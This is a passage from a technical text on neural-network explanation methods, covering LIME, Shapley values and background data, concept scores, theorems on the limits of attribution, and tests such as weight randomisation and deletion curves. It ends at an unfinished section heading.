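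Variants close to the original count for more. Each variant z has the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is its distance from the original input x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME approximates the model with a weighted sum,

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

in which zᵢ is 1 if part i is on and 0 if it is off. If f(z) is the model's probability for the class, LIME chooses the coefficients w that make the total of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over all variants as small as possible. The display shows these coefficients as bars. To keep it short, a selection step first limits the sum to a fixed number of parts, such as ten, so a part without a bar may still have had some influence.

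In one example by Ribeiro et al., an image network's top answer for a picture of an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar", with a probability of 32%. The segments that counted towards this answer included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. The researchers argue that such a display can increase trust in a network even when its answer is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. That may reassure an auditor, but an operator who accepts the answer will still misidentify the guitar.

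A sum of parts cannot represent everything a model does. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular segments cannot explain the label. The sum can also fit the model badly when the effect of one part depends on another. Software can measure the fit and show it beside the bars.

The choice of segments also affects the result. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. Many documents in this dataset carry an identification code that gives away the type, a spurious signal that earlier researchers had found. When each box of text was a segment, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, a standard superpixel algorithm, the code was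 among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it. The comparison covers only documents where LIME had ranked the code first using text boxes, so it leaves out any cases where SLIC did better. But it shows that an auditor can miss a fault in a network because of a setting in the explanation method.

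Text boxes also made LIME more stable. Telnoff and colleagues repeated each run with new random variants and scored how closely the rankings matched, with 1 meaning identical order. The average score was 0.93 for text boxes, 0.79 for SLIC and 0.43 for Quickshift, another superpixel algorithm. The weighted sum accounted for only about 56% of the variation in the network's output even with text boxes, and for 22% with SLIC.

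### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In a factor display, the players are the factors and the winnings are the change in output that they produce together. If v(S) is the output when only the factors in a set S are present, and M is the number of factors, then the attribution of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

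The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of factors in the set, and the exclamation mark stands for a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The result is the average amount that factor i adds when the factors are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose a model's output is 0.1 with neither of two factors, 0.3 with A only, 0.2 with B only and 0.8 with both. If A is added first, it raises the output by 0.2 and B then raises it by 0.5. If B is added first, it raises the output by 0.1 and A then raises it by 0.6. The average increase is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, so the two bars add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.1 and 0.8.

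The bars do not show how much of this model's output depends on A and B being present together. A alone adds 0.2 and B alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.4, more than half of the total increase, appears only when both factors are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. A model that outputs 0.1 with neither factor, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.8 with both has the same bars, although its factors work independently. The difference matters to an operator who learns that B was a recording error. Subtracting B's bar from the output gives 0.5, which is correct for the second model, but the first model outputs 0.3 without B.

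Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now the best-known way of applying Shapley values to models. They showed that LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods all express an output as a sum of attributions, and that only Shapley values give such a sum three desirable properties: the attributions add up exactly to the output, a missing factor gets zero, and if the model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall. Even with these properties, the bars are not a reliable guide to every question about a model, and a later impossibility theorem also applies to SHAP.

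LIME lacks the first property. If a variant's weight halves with each factor it lacks, LIME's coefficients for the first model above are 0.47 for A and 0.37 for B. Together with the constant w₀, they add up to 0.76 instead of 0.8. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of sum but uses different weights, which force the sum to match the output exactly when all factors are present and when none are. In the example, the best fit gives 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, which are the Shapley values.

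An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of factors. Six factors have 64 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so software usually runs the model on a sample of these combinations. This can still take a long time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to compute Kernel SHAP for 9,000 loan cases with ten factors each.

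### What "absent" means

Most models cannot run with a factor missing. A credit model needs some number for income, so the software must fill in a substitute. It can use one fixed baseline, as Integrated Gradients does, or draw values from a set of other cases, called the background data, and average the model's outputs.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much this matters with a deliberately simple hiring model for a moving company. The model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0, regardless of lifting ability. In the company's data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The average score is 0.9, so the display has to account for the extra 0.1 scored by a man who lifts well.

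The conditional approach fills in the missing factor only from applicants who share the known one. All the good lifters in the data are men, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to raise the expected score to 1. Whichever factor comes first therefore gets the whole 0.1, and averaging over the two orders gives each 0.05. An auditor would conclude that the model relies equally on both, although it doesn't use lifting at all. The marginal approach fills in the missing factor from all applicants, regardless of the known one. Being male then gets 0.1 and lifting gets 0, which matches how the model works.

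To get this result, the marginal approach has to run the model on women who lift well, and there are none in the data. The simple hiring model's output for them is clear, but a trained network's output for a combination absent from its training data may be arbitrary. The conditional approach avoids such combinations, which is the main argument for it. Its bars show what can be inferred about the output from each factor in the data, including factors the model never uses.

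In practice, conditional Shapley values can also credit variables that a model doesn't use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients that used only three of ten variables. Conditional Shapley values gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave all ten variables identical bars. The noise made every value unique, so fixing any one of a patient's values left only that patient to average over. Whichever variable was fixed first got the whole difference, and averaging over all the orders gave every variable an equal share. Including similar patients in the average reduces the problem, but the bars then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

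Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but their practical version of Kernel SHAP assumes that the factors are independent and fills them in marginally. Two displays labelled "SHAP" can therefore measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the conditional and marginal definitions agree only when the factors are statistically independent, which is rare in real data. They want studies to report such choices along with the attributions. The marginal definition is usually better for an auditor who wants to know what a model uses, provided the model behaves sensibly on the combinations of factors that this definition creates.

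A reader cannot tell from the bar chart which definition it uses. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, showed fraud analysts eight versions of Shapley values. Each version appeared in the same interface, with a risk score, a bar chart and short written reasons, and only the numbers and the reasons based on them changed.

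### How background data change the bars

Each bar describes a difference from the background data, so a common value tends to get a small bar. Merrick and Taly's second hiring model accepts only men who lift well, so it rejects every woman. When the background is all applicants, the marginal bars for an accepted man are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting well, because 90% of applicants are men and only 50% lift well. An auditor could easily miss the discrimination in this display. When the background is only the female applicants, both bars are 0.5.

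In a model that is a weighted sum of independent numerical factors, a factor's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Someone of average height gets a bar of zero for height, even if height has a large weight in the model. Using zero instead of the average as the baseline may not help. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, and comparing a patient with a person of zero height and weight makes little sense.

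Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the background to suit the question. They trained a model on real loans to predict whether a borrower would default, and looked at an applicant who scored 0.28 and whom the model would reject. The table shows the applicant's bars for two backgrounds.

| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
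| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average score of the comparison group | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The first column includes comparisons with other rejected applicants, and three of the factors seem irrelevant. The second shows what distinguished this application from the successful ones, which a rejected applicant is more likely to want to know, and all five factors contribute. Neither column is wrong, but a display with only one of them needs a label identifying the comparison used.

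An average over the background can also cancel out large effects. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, while temperature had 47. But the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons with other hours. Its attribution was positive against some hours and negative against others. Merrick and Taly therefore advise looking at the spread of the attributions before relying on the average.

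Most software uses only a sample of the background data, so the bars can change from one run to the next. With 100 reference cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's average ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so even its direction is uncertain. Hwang and colleagues also used samples of 100, and computed Kernel SHAP five times for each case with the same model and input. On one large credit dataset, the factor that was most important on average came first in only 70.2% of the runs, compared with about 96% to 97% on two smaller datasets. They do not attribute all of this variation to the background, because the sampling of factor combinations may also have varied between runs. Either way, an operator who reads only the top reason may see a different reason for the same decision if the software is run again.

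### Factors inside a network

LIME and SHAP weigh parts of the input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead weighs groups of features that the network has learned. Suppose a layer has 500 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. That is 98,000 numbers for one image, far too many to look at. The method arranges them in a table V with 196 rows, one for each position, and 500 columns, one for each feature map. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as a product of two much smaller ones:

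V ≈ W × H

With six factors, W has 196 rows and 6 columns and shows how strongly each factor is present at each position. H has 6 rows and 500 columns and shows which feature maps make up each factor. No number in either table can be negative, so factors can only add to each other. In the researchers' experience, this makes the factors more independent and easier to recognise.

The display shows each factor with an example picture, made by adjusting an image until it strongly activates that group of features. Laying the factor's column in W over the photograph shows where the factor occurs. The factor's contribution to the output is its activation times the gradient of the output, summed over all cells and feature maps. If a factor accounts for an activation of 3 where the gradient is 0.2, and an activation of 1 where the gradient is −0.1, it contributes 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This is exact only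 if the rest of the network behaves like a weighted sum. Saturation affects this method as it does plain gradient maps, so an important factor can get a tiny bar.

Developers also choose what the factorisation preserves. The researchers' main example reproduces the activations as closely as possible, so it favours whatever the network detected most strongly. A weakly detected feature could be missing from all six factors even if it decided the output. The researchers note that developers can instead factorise the gradients, to learn what would change the output, or the attributions, to learn what produced it.

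The example pictures can also be misleading. The researchers found several floppy-ear detectors in one network that responded to slightly different ears, so giving them all the same name loses information. Other neurons responded to unrelated things, such as both cats and cars, and one picture cannot represent both. The researchers also had doubts about attribution itself, but considered it sound between neighbouring layers and, in their experience, more consistent for high-level features than for pixels.

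This method calculates new factors for every image, so the third factor in one image has no connection with the third factor in the next. That makes the method awkward to use on an agent that plays a video game and sees thousands of frames. Developers can solve this by factorising the activations from many frames together, so that each factor keeps its meaning throughout the game. They can then compute each factor's contribution to the agent's choice of action or to the agent's estimate of future reward.

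### Concept scores and reward bars

With TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues, people name a factor first and then look for it in the network. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a developer collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and finds the direction in a layer's activations that best separates the two sets. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". It doesn't measure how much the network's score would rise. Because the TCAV score describes a whole class, it is more useful to an auditor than to an operator judging a single picture.

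Reward-decomposition bars are for agents that learn by collecting rewards. If the designers build the reward from named parts, the agent can learn a separate forecast for each part and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose the agent expects 5 points from coins and −1 from damage if it goes left, and 8 and −6 if it goes right. It goes left, with a total of 4 against 2, and the bars show that it gives up coins to avoid damage. The bars need no approximation, because the agent chooses by their sum. But they show only what the agent expects, not whether it based that expectation on an enemy or on something in the background.

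### Where, what and who named it

A saliency map shows where the evidence was, but viewers have to decide what it was. A factor display identifies the evidence using names or pictures that someone selected beforehand. The two kinds overlap, since LIME's image segments are both places and factors, and the factorised displays also show locations. In general, viewers of a saliency map can misidentify a highlighted region, while a name in a factor display can be wrong or incomplete before anyone views it.

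Changing the list of factors changes the bars even when the facts of a case stay the same. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into ranges can make age look less important for the same person and the same model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains that the Shapley value for a group of related fields generally differs from the sum of the fields' separate values. A rejected applicant also cannot tell from a bar for "revolving credit" whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

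Neither a saliency map nor a factor display would easily reveal that a pneumonia network relied on the hospital traces in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. A factor called "hospital traces" would separate them from signs of disease, but someone would first have to suspect the problem and find a way to measure the traces.

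## What mathematics shows about the limits of attribution

An exact attribution can still mislead a viewer about a network. Several theorems explain why, and most rest on examples small enough to check by hand.

### Different scores with the same probabilities

A classifier converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that this amount can vary with the input, which changes the gradients of the scores.

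Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its scores for two classes are 3x₁ and 0. The probability of class 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3x₁))

A second network adds 5x₂ to both scores, making them 3x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂. The difference is still 3x₁, so the two networks give the same probabilities for every input. But in the second network, the gradient of the score for class 1 is (3, 5) instead of (3, 0). A saliency map of this score would mark x₂ as the more important input, although x₂ has no effect on any probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce such a pair of networks by chance.

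Developers can avoid the problem by attributing a quantity that the added amount cannot change. The difference between the two scores has the gradient (3, 0) in both networks. The logarithm of the probability also works, with the gradient (3(1 − p), 0) in both. Its map becomes faint when the network is very confident, as a map of the probability does, but with two classes every pixel fades by the same factor, so the pattern stays the same. With more classes, a developer who uses score differences has to choose a rival class, and "cat rather than dog" may have a different map from "cat rather than lynx". Viewers need to know which quantity the developer attributed, and Sarpong and Commey include this in their reporting checklist.

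Gradients of a network's scores could look like almost anything, yet they often show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the scores also reflect how typical an image is of its class, which the classification task does not require. To test this, they trained a network on small photographs in 100 classes so that its scores matched the distribution of real images more closely. Its gradient maps became clearer and did better on measures of quality, while a worse match had the opposite effect. A clear outline of a dog may therefore show what the network has learned about how dogs look, rather than what it uses to tell dogs from other animals.

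### Baselines and shifted inputs

Some maps also depend on how a developer stores the pixels. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same pictures with values from −1 to 0. If a neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, and the new inputs are x + m, the second network only needs the bias b − w·m:

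w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Everything after the first layer stays the same, including the outputs, and the gradients don't change either. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline produced different ones.

A single pixel with a weight of 2 shows why. In the first network, a white pixel has the value 1 and an attribution of 2 × 1 = 2, and a black pixel gets 0. In the second network, a white pixel has the value 0 and gets 0, and a black pixel gets 2 × (−1) = −2. Both sets of attributions are correct, but the shift changed the zero baseline from black to white, so the first set compares the picture with a black image and the second compares it with a white one.

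Much of the problem disappears if developers define the baseline by its appearance. Kindermans and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image in both networks. This approach fails if the shift differs from pixel to pixel, unless the developer shifts the baseline in the same way. SmoothGrad doesn't help, because averaging over noisy copies keeps whatever dependence the underlying method has. Developers must still choose between black, white and other baselines, and there is no mathematical way to decide which is right. Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can also alter a model's maps without changing its outputs.

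### Maps that redraw the image

Guided Backpropagation passes the shift test but has a more serious weakness. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a simple convolutional network with random weights, the method's map is approximately the input image, whatever class it is supposed to explain.

A first-layer neuron is active on a small patch of the image if its filter, a list of weights, gives a positive sum when multiplied by the patch. For that patch, the backward pass adds up the filters of the active neurons, each multiplied by the gradient from the layer above. In a random network these gradients are negative as often as positive, so the filters in a plain gradient map tend to cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative gradients, so it adds up the active filters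 with only positive multipliers.

Suppose the patch has two pixels and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). For the patch (1, 0), the first two filters are active, and their sum is (2, 0). For the patch (0, 1), the first and third are active, and their sum is (0, 2). Each sum is the patch at twice the brightness. With many random filters, the parts of the active filters at right angles to the patch cancel in the same way. The class affects only the multipliers, which have the same average for every class. For filters that cover 3 by 3 colour pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to recover the patch with an error below 0.1.

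Training changes the filters, which makes the recovery only partial. Early filters mostly respond to edges, so the map keeps outlines and loses flat areas, but it still hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that a trained network called it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The Guided Backpropagation map barely changed, although the plain gradient map changed a great deal.

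Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation have a similar weakness for a different reason. They pass on only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that, under mild conditions, a long series of such multiplications gives nearly the same pattern whatever the starting point. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that lower layer. The table tracks relevance that starts entirely on the "cat" neuron or entirely on the "dog" neuron.

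| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two maps are almost identical. Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passes 150% straight down and −50% across, the totals are still 1, but after two layers the maps are (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5).

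Sixt and colleagues found this convergence in real networks. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the positive-only maps for the two classes were practically indistinguishable. The basic relevance rule, which keeps negative contributions, does not converge, nor do plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME or SHAP. A common compromise uses the basic rule in the last layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. In one network they tested with this compromise, the later layers could change how bright each region was but not the details within it. Sixt and colleagues say this limitation may do little harm where simple local features are enough to identify a disease and the image contains no evidence for a competing class.

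Such maps do depend on the later layers to some extent. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, use one argument to explain why both families recover the image. The argument requires only that filters point equally in all directions. Their theory predicts that randomizing the later weights, a common test, will hardly change the maps, whereas deleting most of those weights will. Their experimental results matched this prediction, and much of the picture disappeared from the maps after the deletions. They conclude that the maps show which information from the image the network uses, and should not be read as importance scores. Even on this reading, an operator cannot use a map that looks the same for "cat" and "dog" to find out why the network chose one of them.

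### What an attribution says about a small change

Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare an input with a baseline, but users often want to know what would happen if a factor changed a little, for example whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these methods' attributions may be no better than guessing for such questions.

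The theorem applies to methods that are complete (the attributions add up to the difference in output from the baseline) and linear, as both of these are. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each factor, each factor gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model. The theorem also requires that, for any behaviour near the input, the class of possible models includes some that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs meet this requirement. At least part of the baseline must also lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

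Models with a single factor x illustrate the idea. For these models, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. In the table, the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. Each model's output follows straight lines between the values shown and continues in the same direction beyond x = 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
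|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

If x is income and the output measures the case for a loan, an applicant sees the same bar for A and B, but a higher income helps under A and hurts under B. Model D has a bar of zero for a factor that matters a great deal. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the survival measure.

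No rule for reading the bars can tell the two models apart better than guessing. Suppose a rule uses only the attribution and answers "rises" with probability q when the attribution is 1. It is right with probability q for model A and 1 − q for model B. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the display and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a rich class of models contains such a pair for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, and for any value of the attribution.

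This is a worst-case result. No reading of the bars is reliable for every model in the class, but the theorem does not imply that trained networks usually resemble model B. It also does not imply that the attributions are wrong about the comparison with the baseline, which is what they measure. Linear models are exempt because their attributions do identify their behaviour. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, and the gradient correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change.

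To test whether attribution methods do as badly on real networks as in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one factor at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost all of the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at predicting the direction of the change and finding the factors the output was most sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate factor, so they are weaker evidence about the whole regions a person sees in a heatmap.

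Switching to another method with the same formal properties is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions.

### Simple models and interchangeable factors

A gradient describes how a model responds to sufficiently small changes in its input, which can be too small to matter. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001 but changes the gradient at x = 0 by 10. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some possible behavior of the model on other cases that the prediction alone does not. Gradients are uninformative if all we know is that the model is a smooth function. SHAP is uninformative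 for decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the factors, if the trees can be of any depth. Collecting more explanations, however many, does not help.

Gradients and SHAP both become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough. If the gradient at an input is 3 and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the output must keep rising for at least 1.5 units. For SHAP, it is enough to know a limit on the depth of the tree. Displays do not normally come with such a guarantee. Günther and colleagues require certainty, so their theorem does not settle whether many explanations could make a conclusion probable. They still consider explanations useful for exploring data and debugging.

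Factors are also hard to rank when two of them carry the same information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. A model that outputs 2x₁ and one that outputs 2x₂ then fit equally well, and training may produce either one by chance. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that with such factors, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduced ranking reversals to below 1%, but the averaged rankings report ties. The average is useful for studying the data, but an auditor has to judge the one model that people will use, and that model may depend on only one of the two factors.

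### Running the model instead

A user with a precise question can often answer it by running the model again. For the four models in the table above, one extra run at x = 1.01 gives 1.01, 0.98, 1 and −0.02, which is enough to show whether each output rises, falls or stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a guarantee for finding out whether a model is sensitive to a factor. Suppose a sensitive model's output changes by at least ε somewhere within a range δ, and its slope is never steeper than L. The chance that n runs at random points reveal this is

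1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm about a model that ignores the factor. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each run misses with probability 0.6, so five runs detect the sensitivity about 92% of the time. The cost rises exponentially with the number of factors that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the same settings need roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%.

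An auditor who suspects a watermark could replace the whole mark and run the model on both versions, as occlusion does for one region. The result applies to that replacement, and the auditor again has to know or assume the slope limit in the guarantee. Stating the question precisely is often harder than running the test. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 research papers on explaining models, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. Some precise questions are also hard to test. For example, covering one region would not remove the hospital traces from Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

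## Tests of whether maps reflect the model

Researchers test indirectly how faithful a map is to a particular trained network, because theorems about simplified networks cannot establish this. They either damage the network and check whether the map changes, or remove the pixels the map marks and check whether the output changes.

### Randomising the network

A map can help find faults in a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back to the input. After each step, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits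 and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed along with the weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* at first described Guided Backpropagation as completely unaffected by randomising the weights. According to a correction in Adebayo's code repository for the paper, randomising the upper layers doesn't change the map, but randomising the lower ones distorts it. The map of a completely random network still looks much like the input image, which fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation roughly redraws the image.

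Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In a picture of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. With the signs included, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because these methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values. Suppose four pixels of a white digit on a black background have the values 0, 1, 1 and 0. Gradients of 3, −2, 4 and 1 give attributions of 0, −2, 4 and 0, while random gradients of −1, 5, −3 and 2 give 0, 5, −3 and 0. Both maps show the shape of the digit, but the pixel that counted against the class now counts for it, and the pixel that counted for it now counts against it. A viewer who sees only absolute values could easily mistake a randomised network's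 map for a trained network's.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps looked very different from those of properly trained networks. However, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's shape. The researchers found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

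### Objections to the randomisation test

A sound method can fail this test because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a digit is usually the only thing in its picture. The correct map of a trained network marks the digit, and a random network's map may mark it too because there is nothing else to respond to, so the two maps can look alike whatever method is used.

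Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which they knew what the network had to use. In one, they put two photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of classes, and labelled the pair by the photograph from the first group. For an espresso next to a baboon, the right answer was "espresso". The Guided Backpropagation map of the trained network marked only the espresso, while the map of a random network marked both photographs. Plain gradients did the same, so both methods passed. The evidence is mainly example maps, and it concerns which object the network used rather than which details of it. Yona and Greenfeld accept that maps should depend on the model, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to help choose between methods.

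A useless method can also pass. One common measure of how alike two maps look, structural similarity, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, C is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.8, the factor is 0.80. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is only 0.005. A program that ignored the network and coloured pixels at random would therefore get an almost perfect result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that this favours plain gradients, whose maps are speckled.

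Binder and colleagues also object to randomising layers from the output down. The lower layers keep their trained weights at first, and these layers have already discarded much of the picture. If they do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark before and after the upper layers are randomised. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in such a network, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

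The choice of test can reverse the ranking of methods. Binder and colleagues replaced regions of images with blurred copies and compared the resulting changes in output with the maps. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three of those methods in the randomisation test.

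Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revised tests. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network's layers starting from the input. Gradient-based methods did worse than before, as expected if noise had helped them. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so the noise that averaging removes explains little of it.

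The second test avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It measures each map's entropy, which is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread evenly over a wide range. The result is

(entropy after randomisation − entropy before) / entropy before

A faithful map should become more disordered when the network does, giving a positive score. Random colouring could do well on the original test, but here it scores about 0 because it is equally disordered before and after the network changes. Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was best throughout.

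These tests can only rule out methods that ignore the network's weights. They cannot show that a map is right, because a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong. Checking whether the network uses the evidence a map marks requires another kind of test, or a network with a planted fault.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, wanted to test maps against the model's behaviour instead of against boxes people had drawn around objects. Their deletion test ranks the pixels by their values in the map and replaces them with a plain colour, starting with the highest-ranked. The network runs again after each step, and the tester plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. If the highest-ranked pixels matter most to the prediction, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small.

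The table shows two invented maps of the same image. Joining the points with straight lines gives the areas in the last row.

| Pixels removed | Probability, map A | Probability, map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Map A is better by this test. The drop can be very fast. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example from Petsiuk and colleagues in which covering about 4% of the pixels changed the network's answer.

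The insertion test works in the opposite direction, starting with a blurred or blank image and restoring the real pixels, the most important first. A large area under the curve is therefore good. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so a map that greatly exaggerates small differences in importance gets the same result as one that shows them accurately.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharply concentrated maps do well at deletion, while diffuse maps do well at insertion because they restore more of the secondary evidence early. This would explain why RISE, whose maps are diffuse, does so well at insertion. The paper prefers deletion because that test starts from a real image, but the paper's own method also ranks first on it.

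### Images unlike the training data

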